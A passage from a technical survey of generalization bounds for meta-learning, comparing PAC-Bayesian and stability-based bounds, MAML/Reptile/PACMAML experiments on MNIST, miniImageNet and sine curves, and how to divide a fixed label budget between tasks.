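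The two bounds also have different implications for what data to collect. The 2014 bound falls below 0.80, the error of guessing, with about 4,060 tasks of 25 examples each or 1,000 tasks of about 2,100 examples each. The 2018 bound falls below 0.80 with 1,000 tasks of 41 examples each, but never does with 25 examples per task, however many tasks there are. Actual learners may not follow either pattern, because these are upper bounds whose forms depend on choices made in the proofs.

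Later authors noticed the problem. Rezazadeh compared the rates and found that, for fixed divergences, the task-level part is of order 1/√m in the 2014 bound and √(log(nm)/m) in the 2018 bound. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, pointed out that D's contribution to Amit and Meir's bound does not vanish as n grows. They proved a bound similar in structure to Pentina and Lampert's and judged it much tighter than the 2018 bound in most practical cases. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* objects more broadly that all two-level PAC-Bayesian bounds need a separate bound for each task and hence a potentially loose union bound. That is true of Amit and Meir's proof, but Pentina and Lampert's union bound combines only two statements, however many tasks there are.

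### The bound as a training objective

Amit and Meir mainly used their theorem to train neural networks, by minimising the bound. Their algorithm, MLAP (Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors), trains in two phases and gives every network weight a mean and a variance. The prior is one set of these means and variances, and each task's posterior is another.

1. On the training tasks, gradient descent adjusts the prior and all n posteriors together to minimise the right-hand side of the bound. A posterior is pulled towards its own task's data and towards the prior, and the prior is pulled towards all the posteriors.
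2. On a new task, the learner starts a posterior at the learned prior and minimises the training error plus the task-level term, with the prior now fixed.

The first phase must store and update n + 1 sets of means and variances. Rothfuss and colleagues describe the underlying problem as nested, because evaluating a prior requires solving every task with it. They avoid this nesting by using a closed-form formula for the best hyper-posterior.

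The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. In one environment each task shuffles the labels at random, so that every image of a 3 might have to be called 7. In the other, each task swaps the positions of 200 pairs of pixels. There were 5 training tasks for shuffled labels and 10 for shuffled pixels, each with 60,000 examples. New tasks had 2,000 examples, and the table gives the average error over 20 of them:

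| Method | Shuffled labels | Shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch, ordinary network | 2.82% | 7.65% |
| Learning from scratch, random weights | 2.27% | 7.92% |
| Starting from a network trained on one task | 1.07% | 7.95% |
| The same, with hand-picked layers frozen | 0.69% | 6.57% |
| MAML | 1.16% | 3.77% |
| MLAP with the 2018 bound | 0.91% | 3.4% |
| MLAP with the 2014 bound | 82.8% | 74.9% |

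With the 2018 bound as its objective, MLAP more than halved the error of learning from scratch in both environments and did slightly better than MAML. On shuffled pixels it also clearly beat the network whose frozen layers the experimenters had picked by hand to suit the environment. The good results don't depend on the 2018 bound, since a variant built on a different single-task bound, due to Seeger, gave similar results (0.75% and 3.54%), as did an objective from Bayesian statistics that has no such guarantee (0.85% and 3.52%).

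With the 2014 bound as its objective, the same algorithm learned almost nothing. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%. Amit and Meir attribute the failure to complexity terms that were out of proportion to the training error, and a rough calculation supports this. In the 2014 bound, each nat of divergence from the prior adds 1/√m to the penalty, or 0.022 for a task with 2,000 examples. The training loss in these experiments was the cross-entropy, which is about 2.3 for a uniform guess over ten classes. A posterior 103 nats from the prior would incur a penalty of 2.3, which would cancel everything it could gain from fitting the data perfectly. In a bound that puts the complexity term under a square root, the same 103 nats would add only about 0.16.

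So the older bound fails as an objective for neural networks but gives the lower value on the running example once n passes 2,000. The size of d explains the difference. When posteriors move by hundreds or thousands of nats, the square root matters far more than anything else. For tasks with 25 examples and a good prior, d is a few nats, and the terms for D and log n dominate.

### Training objective versus guarantee

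The bound was uninformative on MNIST, even though the errors were low. Amit and Meir gave the hyper-prior a standard deviation of 2,000 and the hyper-posterior one of 0.001. By the formula in their paper, these widths alone contribute about 14 nats to D. At their confidence level of 90%, the environment-level term is then about 1.5 for 5 tasks and 1.04 for 10, so the bound is vacuous even before counting any error on the tasks.

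The true value is even higher, because the paper's formula includes those 14 nats only once, but for Gaussians in many dimensions they arise once per parameter of the prior. The network for shuffled labels has about 22,000 weights, each with a mean and a variance, so D is around 600,000 nats. No meta-learning paper had reported a numerical value for its bound by then, according to *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*.

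The tasks also depart from the theorem's assumption that each task's examples are drawn independently. Since 60,000 is the size of the whole MNIST training set, all the training tasks reused the same images.

### How many tasks a useful prior needed

Amit and Meir also varied the number of training tasks, using the Seeger variant. For shuffled labels, priors learned from one or two tasks raised the error on new tasks above the 2.27% of learning from scratch. With three or more tasks, the learned prior helped, and the error kept falling as they added tasks. For shuffled pixels, they compared environments with 100, 200 and 300 swaps. The more the tasks differed, the more of them the learner needed before its prior beat learning from scratch.

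The harm probably comes from which weights the prior holds fixed. After training on several label shufflings, the learned prior gave the lower layers small variances, so they hardly changed on a new task, and gave the output layer large ones. For shuffled pixels the pattern was reversed, and the input layer was free to change. One task gives no evidence about which layers need this freedom, so a prior learned from it can tie the output layer to one shuffling. Merely starting from a network trained on one task did no harm for shuffled labels (1.07%), presumably because nothing then pulled the weights back to their starting values.

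A later experiment supports this reading. In MLAP, the prior is both the starting point for a new task and the point towards which the penalty pulls. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024) learned the two separately in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*. This lowered the error on shuffled labels from 13.7% to 7.9%. It made no difference on shuffled pixels, because the two learned distributions were almost identical.

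### Smaller tasks

Three tasks are very few, but each had 60,000 examples, and a new task had 2,000, or 200 per class. This is not few-shot learning, as Amit and Meir themselves say when they compare their method with MAML, which suits few-shot problems better. Two later papers reran MLAP with the 2018 bound on smaller tasks:

| Experiment | Training tasks | Examples in each | Examples in a new task | Error, shuffled labels | Error, shuffled pixels |
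|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amit and Meir | 5 (labels), 10 (pixels) | 60,000 | 2,000 | 0.91% | 3.4% |
| Rezazadeh | 5 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 7.95% | 31.4% |
| Zakerinia and colleagues | 10 | 600 | 100 | 13.7% | 9.9% |

None of the gaps between rows in the table can be attributed to n or m alone, because the runs differed in several ways at once. On shuffled pixels, tasks of 600 examples gave a much lower error than tasks of 8,000, even though the new tasks were also smaller. But those runs also differed in the number of tasks and the kind of pixel shuffling, and Rezazadeh trained for half as many passes over the data as Amit and Meir and used a much narrower hyper-prior.

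Comparisons within one experiment are safer. Zakerinia and colleagues tested new tasks with only 100 examples each, or ten per class. Compared with learning each task independently, MLAP reduced the error from 19.6% to 13.7% on shuffled labels and from 28.9% to 9.9% on shuffled pixels. A prior learned from 10 tasks of 600 images therefore removed about two thirds of the error on shuffled pixels.

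They also computed the bounds on an artificial environment with small tasks. Each task was to separate points in a square by a line, given five labelled examples, and the lines were similar across tasks. With fewer than 20 training tasks, both the 2014 and the 2018 bound were vacuous. Their own bound, which again pools the examples of all tasks but keeps the square root, dropped below 1 at 10 tasks.

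For tasks this small, the 2018 formula cannot give an informative value. With m = 5 and 95% confidence, its two complexity terms add up to more than 1 for every n, even if both divergences are zero. The task-level term has a denominator of 8, and log(2nm/δ) is greater than 8 when there are 15 or more tasks, so that term alone exceeds 1. With fewer than 15 tasks, adding the environment-level term brings the sum above 1.

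## 2020 to 2021, bounds that match how few-shot learners are trained

The 2014 and 2018 bounds assume that the learner adapts to all m examples of a training task and is scored by its error on those same examples. They also assume that new tasks have as many examples as the training tasks, so k = m. MAML fits neither assumption because it is scored on separate query images, which count towards m but not k. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups proved bounds for this way of training, and the task-level gap disappears in some of these bounds.

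### Scoring on a separate query set

Once a learner has adapted to a support set, its predictor is fixed. The query examples are fresh draws from the same task and had no influence on the predictor, so its average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its true error. This holds even with a single query example, though the estimate can be too high or too low on any given task. Error on the support set is usually lower than the true error, because the learner chose the predictor to fit those examples.

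For fixed starting weights, each training task therefore gives one number between 0 and 1, whose expected value equals the transfer risk. A whole task now has the same role as a single example in ordinary learning. A gap remains only because the learner has just n such numbers and uses them to choose its starting weights.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning*, turned this argument into a theorem by adapting Maurer's stability bound. Let β′ be the most that deleting one training task can change the learner's query error on any task. If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

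transfer risk ≤ average query error + 2β′ + (4nβ′ + M) · √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

This bound lacks the 2β term that Maurer's bound includes for the learner's sensitivity to single examples within a task. For smooth losses that do not change too steeply, Chen and colleagues show that training on one task at a time by stochastic gradient descent gives a β′ of order 1/n. The gap then shrinks like 1/√n, whatever k and m are.

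In the running example, the bound on the gap is 0.20 if β′ is 1/n and 0.82 if it is 5/n, so the bound depends heavily on the constant multiplying 1/n. That constant grows with the number of training steps, and Chen and colleagues do not calculate it for a real network.

Other proofs lead to the same division between learners. Reptile is a relative of MAML that adapts to all of a task's examples and then moves its starting weights towards the adapted ones. In *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning* (2021), the bound for Reptile includes a within-task term that vanishes for MAML and prototypical networks. Prototypical networks average the features of each class's support images and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning* (2021) gives an information-theoretic bound for MAML-style training, which depends on how much information the learner's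 output carries about the query examples, given the support examples.

Some few-shot learners cannot be trained on support error. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, always labels its own support images correctly, so its support error is zero whatever features it uses. Chen and colleagues therefore compared query scoring with training on the leave-one-out error, which Maurer had also used. Leave-one-out training uses every example for both adapting and scoring, but it reintroduces a stability term because the learner adapts with one example fewer in training than on a new task. For prototypical networks, this term is of order 1/k.

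They tested MAML and a similar method, bilevel programming, on sine curves, and MAML and prototypical networks on classifying miniImageNet images. With query scoring, the gap fell towards zero as n grew, even with one support image and one query image per class. They then held n at 1,000 and varied the size of the support set. On the sine curves, the leave-one-out gap started high and dropped quickly as they added examples, while the query-scoring gap was small throughout. The query-scoring gap also looked flat for prototypical networks between 5 and 30 images per class, and for bilevel programming between 2 and 20,000 points per curve.

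How well this supports the theorem is disputed. Chen and colleagues point out that the gap itself may still depend on k even if the upper bound does not contain k. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (2020), one referee thought that the gap did fall with more support examples in some of the plots. The referee also objected that the stability result does not hold for networks with ReLU units, which the experiments used, and that uniform stability does not depend on the data, so it is the same for real and random labels. The NeurIPS meta-review called the results consistent with the theory but a bit noisy, and noted that they lacked error bars.

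### What k and m still determine

The error depends on k even if the gap does not. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?*, trained a network with this kind of split on miniImageNet. Its accuracy on new 5-way tasks was 48.8% with one labelled image per class and 63.6% with five. A bound that depends only on n can hold equally well in both cases, because the average query error already includes the effect of k.

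The running example assumes zero training error. This is plausible on a support set of 25 images, which a large network can fit completely, but not on query images. If a learner has a query error of 37% and a gap of at most 0.20, its error is guaranteed to be at most 57%, not 20% as with zero training error.

The number of query examples, m − k, affects how noisy each task's score is. With one query image, a task's score is either 0 or 1, whereas with 75 it is close to the true error on that task. Chen and colleagues' bound covers the noisiest case, so a larger query set does not tighten it. *Improving Few-Shot Learning through Multi-task Representation Learning Theory* (2020) argues that such a result is of little practical use when the number of tasks cannot grow, because it does not show what else could improve the learner.

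### Training tasks larger than new tasks

*Bridging the Gap Between Practice and PAC-Bayes Theory in Few-Shot Meta-Learning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) addresses the assumption that k = m, meaning that training tasks and new tasks have the same number of examples. Labelled data are often plentiful for training tasks but scarce for new ones, and a bound that requires equal sizes cannot use the extra examples.

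Their Theorem 3 covers the simplest strategy, in which the learner adapts to all m examples of each training task and its score is the error on those same m examples. With D and d defined as before (the divergence of the hyper-posterior, and the average divergence of a task's posterior), it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

transfer risk ≤ empirical multi-task risk + (1/λ + 1/(nγ)) · D + d/γ + C + Δ

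The positive numbers λ and γ are fixed in advance, and C collects terms that do not depend on what the learner learned. The last term, Δ, is the price of the mismatch:

Δ = (1/λ) · log E[ exp( λ · (Rₖ(P) − Rₘ(P)) ) ]

Rₖ(P) is the expected error on a new task of a learner that starts from the prior P and adapts to k examples. Rₘ(P) is the same with m examples, and E averages over priors drawn from the hyper-prior. If k = m, Δ is zero. If every prior leads to an error of 30% after k = 5 examples and 10% after m = 100, Δ is 0.20, the amount by which the training score understates the error of a learner that will get only 5 examples. Using more examples per training task widens this difference, so it can make the bound worse.

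Theorem 4 removes Δ by changing the training strategy. From the m examples of each training task, the learner draws a subsample of size k and adapts only to that. Its score is the error on all m examples. Learners now adapt under the same conditions in training and in use, and the bound becomes

transfer risk ≤ average error on all m examples after adapting to k + (1/λ + 1/(nγ)) · D + d/γ + C

The divergence d now comes from adapting to k examples, so larger training tasks don't increase it. If γ is set to √m, as in the 2014 bound, and the learner still adapts to 25 examples, the task-level part in the running example falls from 0.43 to 0.21 at m = 100 and 0.07 at m = 1,000.

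Ding and colleagues describe the gap as shrinking like 1/m, a rate they get by making γ proportional to m. For errors between 0 and 1, however, C contains the term γ/(8m), which then stays constant as m grows. They note that the whole bound keeps shrinking if γ is instead proportional to √m, at the slower rate of 1/√m, but that making γ proportional to m usually gives a tighter bound in practice.

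Theorem 4 still has a task-level term because the score includes the k examples that the learner adapted to. The theorem also holds if the score uses only the other m − k examples, as in MAML, but the unbiasedness argument shows that no task-level term is needed then.

### MAML and Reptile as special cases

Both algorithms follow from these bounds if each distribution the learner produces shrinks to a single point. Let the hyper-posterior put all its weight on one vector of starting weights, p, and let the posterior for task i put all its weight on one vector of adapted weights, wᵢ. The hyper-prior is a Gaussian around zero with variance σ₀², and the prior is a Gaussian around p with variance σ². Up to a constant, the divergences become squared distances, and minimising the bound means minimising

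average loss of wᵢ on task i + (1/λ + 1/(nγ)) · ‖p‖²/(2σ₀²) + average of ‖p − wᵢ‖²/(2γσ²)

The rule that produces wᵢ from p determines the algorithm:

- If wᵢ = p, there is no adaptation, and the result is ordinary pretraining on all the tasks together.
- If wᵢ is the best compromise between fitting all m examples and staying close to p, the gradient simplifies. Apart from the pull of p towards zero, it is proportional to the average of p − wᵢ. Each step moves the starting weights towards the adapted ones, which is Reptile's update.
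- If wᵢ comes from a few gradient steps on a subsample of size k, and σ² grows without limit so that the distance term vanishes, what remains is the loss after adaptation, differentiated through the adaptation steps. This is MAML.

Reptile therefore corresponds to Theorem 3, and MAML to Theorem 4, which lacks Theorem 3's penalty Δ. The derivation explains the form of both objectives but gives neither algorithm a finite guarantee. The constant it drops is infinite because a single point has infinite KL divergence from any Gaussian.

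Ding and colleagues also derived a new algorithm, PACMAML, from Theorem 4. Its posterior multiplies each predictor's prior weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the predictor's loss on the subsample. The gradient for the starting weights combines the loss on all m examples with a correction that compares a learner fitted to the subsample with one fitted to all m. Computing this gradient takes only first derivatives, whereas MAML has to differentiate through its own gradient steps. In a test that adapted the upper half of BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, PACMAML used 33 GB of memory, compared with 120 GB for MAML.

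### Experiments that vary m while k stays fixed

Ding and colleagues tested the effect of the mismatch on sine curves, with n = 20 training tasks and k = 5 points for each new curve. They varied the number of points per training task, m, from 5 to 100, and averaged the results over 40 models. MAML and PACMAML always adapted to 5 points, while Reptile and PACOH (the method of Rothfuss and colleagues) adapted to all m points.

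The error of MAML and PACMAML fell all the way to m = 100. For Reptile and PACOH it was U-shaped, falling at first and then rising as m moved far beyond k. The bounds match this only in part. The bound from Theorem 4 fell steadily, but the one from Theorem 3 rose from the start, where the measured error was still falling. (Both calculations left out some constant terms.)

On miniImageNet they used 5-way 1-shot tasks (k = 5), with only the top layer of the network adapting. Accuracy on new tasks, with standard errors of about 0.9 points, was:

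| Examples per training task (m) | MAML | MAML, first derivatives only | PACOH | PACMAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.3% | 41.8% | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| 20 | 48.0% | 44.3% | 37.0% | 49.1% |
| 40 | 47.8% | 46.2% | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| 80 | 48.1% | 45.7% | 44.6% | 50.1% |

Using eight times as many images per task made no clear difference to MAML and improved PACMAML by about two points. Ding and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because the test classes differ from the training classes, which larger training tasks cannot fix. PACOH did worst when m was closest to k, the opposite of what the mismatch penalty predicts. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the top layer fits all the labels of a small task and leaves the layers below with no errors to learn from. These image results therefore support scoring on unseen examples, but not the U-shape.

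In the language experiment, Ding and colleagues trained BERT on tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark, with m = 256 examples each, and then adapted it to 12 other classification tasks. With 4 examples per class, average accuracy was 51.6% for PACMAML, 50.5% for PACOH and 48.2% for MAML. With 16 per class, it was 59.2%, 58.2% and 57.4%, respectively. PACOH adapted to all 256 examples and still beat MAML, so beating MAML did not require adapting to a subsample. Ding and colleagues mention that sensitivity to its learning rates may have hurt MAML. The new tasks came from different sources than the training tasks, a shift that the theorems do not cover.

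### Stability in place of a divergence for each task

Alec Farid and Anirudha Majumdar took a different route in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*. They kept the PAC-Bayesian argument across tasks but used stability within each task. The learner has a distribution over starting weights, and D is its divergence from a distribution fixed in advance. A deterministic algorithm such as gradient descent then adapts the weights. Let β be the most that replacing one support example can change the loss on any data point, averaged over the draw of the starting weights. For losses between 0 and 1 and at least 8 training tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ,

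transfer risk ≤ average training error after adaptation + √[ (D + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ] + β

The proof applies the single-task PAC-Bayesian bound with whole training sets in place of examples, which limits the expected training error on future tasks. Stability then limits how far the expected true error can exceed the expected training error. The bound has no divergence term for each task, and the proof needs no union bound over tasks. The square-root term is 0.12 on the running example, so a useful guarantee depends on β being small. A learner that takes only a few small gradient steps changes little when one example changes, so the bound is lower for starting weights that need only a short adaptation.

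A second version of the bound allows for query data. The learner adapts to k support examples and is scored by its average error on all m examples, which shrinks the stability term from β to (k/m) · β. With k = 25 and m = 100, that term is a quarter of its original size. Scoring on the query examples alone would also give a valid bound, although Farid and Majumdar regard the support examples as a necessary part of the score. The average query error is an unbiased estimate of the learner's error on new examples from the task, so the stability term drops out, leaving only the square-root term. On average this bound is never looser, because β is at least as large as the amount by which support error is too low.

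They computed the bound at 99% confidence on two small problems, after giving each method held-out data for choosing its prior. The first was to separate points inside a circle from points outside it, where the circle changes from task to task. The second, Mini-Wiki, was to assign sentences to one of four Wikipedia articles. The loss is a version of cross-entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so these are not error rates:

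| Problem | Their bound | Other bounds | Their measured loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 10 examples | 0.22 | 0.34 and 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Mini-Wiki, 1 example per class | 0.50 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Mini-Wiki, 5 examples per class | 0.51 | 0.63 and 0.73 | 0.39 |

The value of 1.05, for Amit and Meir's method, is an estimate that omits the final step needed to make it a guarantee. On circles, the new bound is within about 0.06 of the measured loss. On Mini-Wiki, more examples per class improved neither the bound nor the measured loss, so Mini-Wiki is of little use for judging the effect of k. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the bound was vacuous, partly because the many weights in a deep convolutional network make D large.

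### Learners that ignore the support set

A low query error on the training tasks can also come from a learner that doesn't adapt at all. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that must estimate how far an object in a picture is rotated from its standard position. Each object is a task, and the support set reveals its standard position. With few training objects, a network can recognise each one and memorise its standard position. It then predicts correctly on new pictures of those objects without using the support set, but fails on new objects.

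Yin and colleagues call this memorisation. They define it as complete when the prediction carries no information about the support set, given the query input and the starting weights. Query scoring does not detect it, because the learner predicts well on fresh examples of the training tasks. The task-level gap is therefore close to zero, and the failure is entirely in the environment-level gap.

The usual few-shot benchmarks prevent memorisation by shuffling labels. A class may be number 1 in one task and number 4 in the next, so its number can be determined only from the support set. When Yin and colleagues gave each class a fixed number, MAML's accuracy on new 20-way Omniglot tasks with one example per class was 7.8%, against 5% for guessing. On 5-way miniImageNet tasks with one example per class, it was 26.3%, compared with 41.1% for a simple nearest-neighbour method. Shuffling is not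 always possible. For example, a system that suggests medicines for a patient's symptoms, with each patient as a task, cannot assign medicines to symptoms at random.

Their remedy limits how much the starting weights can store. They draw the weights that do not adapt from a distribution, and add to the training loss a penalty on that distribution's divergence from a fixed Gaussian. This divergence is the quantity D in the bounds. The weights that adapt to the support set are not penalised, so the learner can fit the training tasks with a smaller penalty by using the support set. Accuracy rose to 83.3% on Omniglot and 43.6% on miniImageNet. On the rotation problem, with 50 training objects and 15 new ones, MAML's mean squared error fell from 5.39 to 2.26. For a second type of learner, the conditional neural process, it fell from 8.48 to 2.89, while ordinary weight decay lowered it only to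 6.86. Some runs of plain MAML did learn to adapt, but the runs that memorised had lower training error, so choosing runs by training error alone would favour memorisation.

To justify the penalty, Yin and colleagues proved a PAC-Bayesian bound that accounts for the split but follows Amit and Meir's proof, with a separate step for each task's query examples. With 25 query examples per task and the other values of the running example, the bound on the gap is 0.96. Treating each task's query error as one observation lowers it to 0.12 for the same learner, data and values, so the difference comes from the proof.

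Farid and Majumdar repeated the Omniglot test with a slightly different set-up and penalised both D and the stability term, with weights tuned by hand. With one example per class, their penalty gave 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the penalty of Yin and colleagues and 23.4% for MAML. With five examples, the two penalties gave similar accuracy, at 95.0% and 94.3%. Their bound is vacuous on this problem, so the results support using its terms as training penalties but do not test its guarantee.

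### When splitting wastes data

When a task's data is split, the learner cannot adapt to the query examples or score on the support examples. Bai and colleagues asked when this drawback outweighs the benefit of splitting. They studied linear regression with the same kind of learner as PL-G, in which ridge regression pulls each task's weights towards a common centre that the meta-learner finds. They compared a version that splits each task's data with one that uses all m examples for both adapting and scoring.

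Without assumptions about the data, the split is safer. With the split, the expected training loss equals the expected loss on new tasks, so training on enough tasks finds the best centre. Bai and colleagues construct a one-dimensional environment in which training without the split converges to the wrong centre, however many tasks are used.

The result is different when each task is exactly linear and has no noise. Both versions then have the right centre as their target, and the question is how fast they approach it. For Gaussian inputs and many tasks, the squared error of the estimated centre is close to a constant divided by n. With the best tuning of each method, and d/m for the ratio of input dimensions to examples per task (d here is the dimension, not a divergence), the constants are proportional to

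- 1 + d/m with a split
- at most the larger of 1 + (5/27)(d/m) and 5/27 + d/m without one

When d = m, these are 2 and 1.19, so the method with a split needs about 1.7 times as many tasks for the same accuracy. In this model, the best split has no support examples. The centre is the average of the tasks' true weights whatever the size of the support set, so adapting to support examples during training doesn't help the learner find it, and the data are better used for scoring. This may not hold if the labels are noisy or the model is wrong.

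Bai and colleagues then compared the two versions on images, using deep networks that differed only in whether they split the data:

| miniImageNet tasks | With a split | Without a split |
|---|---|---|
| 5-way, 1 image per class | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| 5-way, 5 images per class | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| 20-way, 1 image per class | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| 20-way, 5 images per class | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The version without a split scored higher every time, by an average of 6.4 points on tieredImageNet, a larger dataset. Part of the advantage may come from a mismatch in support size. In the 5-image settings, each training task had six images per class. The network with a split was trained to adapt to three of them but had to adapt to five on new tasks, while the other network was trained to adapt to all six. In the 1-image settings, the network with a split was trained to adapt to one image per class, the same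 number it got on new tasks, and its disadvantage was smaller.

In contrast to these results, Ding and colleagues found that PACOH, which does not split, did much worse than MAML on the same dataset, but the two experiments adapted different parts of the network. Bai and colleagues let the whole network adapt, with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. Ding and colleagues let only the top layer adapt, and by their account it overfitted. The image results of Bai and colleagues are also consistent with the U-shaped error on sine curves, because their training tasks had only one more image per class than the learner would get on a new task, while Reptile and PACOH got worse on sine curves only when m was many times k.

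## 2019 to 2022, experiments on splitting a fixed number of labels

Labels cost money, so anyone collecting data for a few-shot learner has to decide how to divide them among tasks. With N labels in total, nm = N, so larger tasks mean fewer tasks. Bounds with a task-level term imply a different best split from bounds without one. Experiments from 2019 to 2022 fit the bounds without that term better, but they also suggest that the number of tasks is a poor measure of how much a learner has seen. Their accuracies come from small image networks of the time, so only the differences within each experiment still matter.

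### The best split when both n and m matter

Many of the bounds have roughly the form

gap ≤ a/√n + b/√m

where a and b collect the divergences and the confidence terms. Substituting n = N/m gives a√(m/N) + b/√m. This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so

- m = (b/a)√N
- n = (a/b)√N
- smallest gap = 2√(ab)/N^(1/4)

With four times as many labels, the number of tasks and the number of examples per task should both double. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many labels.

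The running example has N = 25,000 labels. In the 2014 bound, a is about 23.8 and b about 2.1, which gives m ≈ 14. The table compares this bound with the 2018 bound and with a hybrid that combines the 2018 environment-level term with the 2014 task-level term. The hybrid is also valid, because each half fails with probability at most δ/2.

| Bound | Gap at n = 1,000, m = 25 | Best n | Best m | Gap at the best split |
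|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.18 | 1,786 | 14 | 1.14 |
| Hybrid | 0.55 | 287 | 87 | 0.46 |
| 2018 | 0.99 | 137 | 183 | 0.64 |

The best task size ranges from 14 to 183, even though the budget and the divergences are the same in every row. It varies with the ratio b/a, which depends on how loose each half of the proof is. These bounds therefore can't be used to predict the best m, but experiments can test whether it grows like √N.

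All three bounds also assume k = m, so changing m changes the new tasks as well. The subsampling bound of Ding and colleagues has the same form and keeps k fixed, but requires m to be at least k.

### The best split when only n matters

If the learner is scored on separate query examples, the gap can shrink like c/√n regardless of m. For a fixed budget of N labels, this equals c√(m/N), so using fewer examples per task always lowers the gap, as long as each task has enough support examples to adapt to and at least one query example.

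Take N = 25,000 again, with D = 20 nats, and use the PAC-Bayesian bound that treats each task's query error as one observation:

| Support examples | Query examples | Tasks (n) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 250 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 1 | 961 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1 | 4,166 | 0.06 |

Going from 75 query examples to one halves the bound on the gap. Cutting the support set from 25 examples to 5 lowers the bound by another 6 points, but leaves only one image per class in a five-way task. In the miniImageNet experiments of Bai and colleagues, accuracy was about 15 points lower with one image per class than with five, so the lost accuracy would outweigh the reduction in the bound.

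As N grows, the gain from more tasks shrinks towards zero. The best support size should then rise to k and stay there, so this kind of bound predicts that the best m levels off, whereas the a/√n + b/√m form predicts that the best m keeps growing.

### MAML on a fixed budget

Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, used MAML to compare ways of dividing a fixed total number of images among training tasks. They drew all the training tasks in advance and used half of each task's images for adapting and half for scoring. New tasks always had five labelled images for each of five classes (k = 25). Ding and colleagues had varied the number of examples per task (m) while keeping the number of tasks (n) fixed, so their larger tasks came with more labels in total.

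On small budgets, the best number of images per class was about 20 for CIFAR-FS, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and about 5 for miniImageNet. As the budget grew, the best number settled at about 7 for CIFAR-FS (m ≈ 35) and 10 for miniImageNet (m ≈ 50). It did not keep growing like √N on either dataset. On miniImageNet, 10 images per class leave five for adapting, the same number as in a new task, while 7 per class on CIFAR-FS leave three or four. The exact optimum is uncertain because the accuracy curves were noisy and nearly flat at large budgets, with five runs per setting.

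The paper also contains a theorem that explains the levelling off in a simpler case. Each task is a linear regression with p input dimensions, and MAML takes one small gradient step. If the query examples outnumber the dimensions, the expected loss on new tasks is approximately

constant + (p/N) · F(m/p)

The constant depends on k but not on m, and F is a fixed function. N only scales the second term, so it has no effect on which m is best. For inputs of unit variance and a small step size α, the best value is

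m ≈ 2p · α^(4/3) · [2(1 + σ²/ν²)]^(1/3)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and ν² measures how widely the tasks' true weights are spread. Noisier labels call for larger tasks, and a learner that hardly adapts (small α) does better with many tiny ones. The formula has no b/√m term because m affects only how well MAML finds its starting point. The new task's own k examples determine how well it adapts from there.

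The best m does not always match k. On sine curves, the best m rose with the label budget and levelled off at about 150 points per curve, half of them for adaptation, even though each new curve had 500 points for adaptation.

These budgets can also overstate how many images had to be labelled, because Cioba and colleagues count an image again whenever it appears in another task. One of their CIFAR-FS experiments has a budget of 50,000 images, but the 64 training classes contain only 38,400.

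### Easy and hard tasks

Cioba and colleagues made CIFAR-FS tasks harder in two ways. In one version, each image had a 20% chance of carrying the wrong label. In the other, all five classes came from the same broad group, such as animals, which made them more alike. When they trained and tested only on hard tasks, the best number of images per class was higher than for easy tasks, even though using more images per class left fewer tasks.

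For a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the result was the opposite. They trained on 333 easy and 333 hard tasks, divided 30 images per class between an easy task and a hard one, and varied the easy task's number from 2 to 28. Accuracy on an equal mixture of new tasks was higher when the easy tasks got more of the images, but only slightly, so an equal division would have lost little accuracy. They suggest that skills learned on easy tasks transfer to hard ones and take fewer examples to learn.

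### Training with one support size and testing with another

In these MAML experiments, a larger m also meant a larger support set, so the effect of having fewer tasks is mixed up with the effect of a mismatch between training and test. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, looked at the mismatch alone. They trained prototypical networks with 1, 5 or 10 support images per class, with no fixed label budget, and tested each network at all three sizes. For a four-layer network on 5-way miniImageNet tasks, the accuracies were:

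| Support images per class in training | 1 at test | 5 at test | 10 at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 64.7% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 67.2% | 72.4% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| Random, from 1 to 10 | 49.4% | 68.0% | 72.3% |

Training with more images per class than at test time hurt performance more than training with fewer. When tested with one image per class, a network trained with ten scored about 9 points lower than a network trained with one. Training with one and testing with ten lost less than 4 points. Mismatches between five and ten images lost at most 1 point, which may partly explain why the MAML curves were so flat.

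Cao and colleagues explain the loss with a lower bound on accuracy. Averaging a class's s support images divides the variance by s. The bound multiplies the spread of features within a class by 1 + 1/s, which is 2 for one image but only 1.1 for ten. Training with ten images therefore puts less weight on reducing this spread than training with one, and relatively more on moving the classes apart. The spread that remains lowers accuracy when only one image per class is available at test time. In the trained networks, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance fell as the number of training images per class rose, which is consistent with this explanation.

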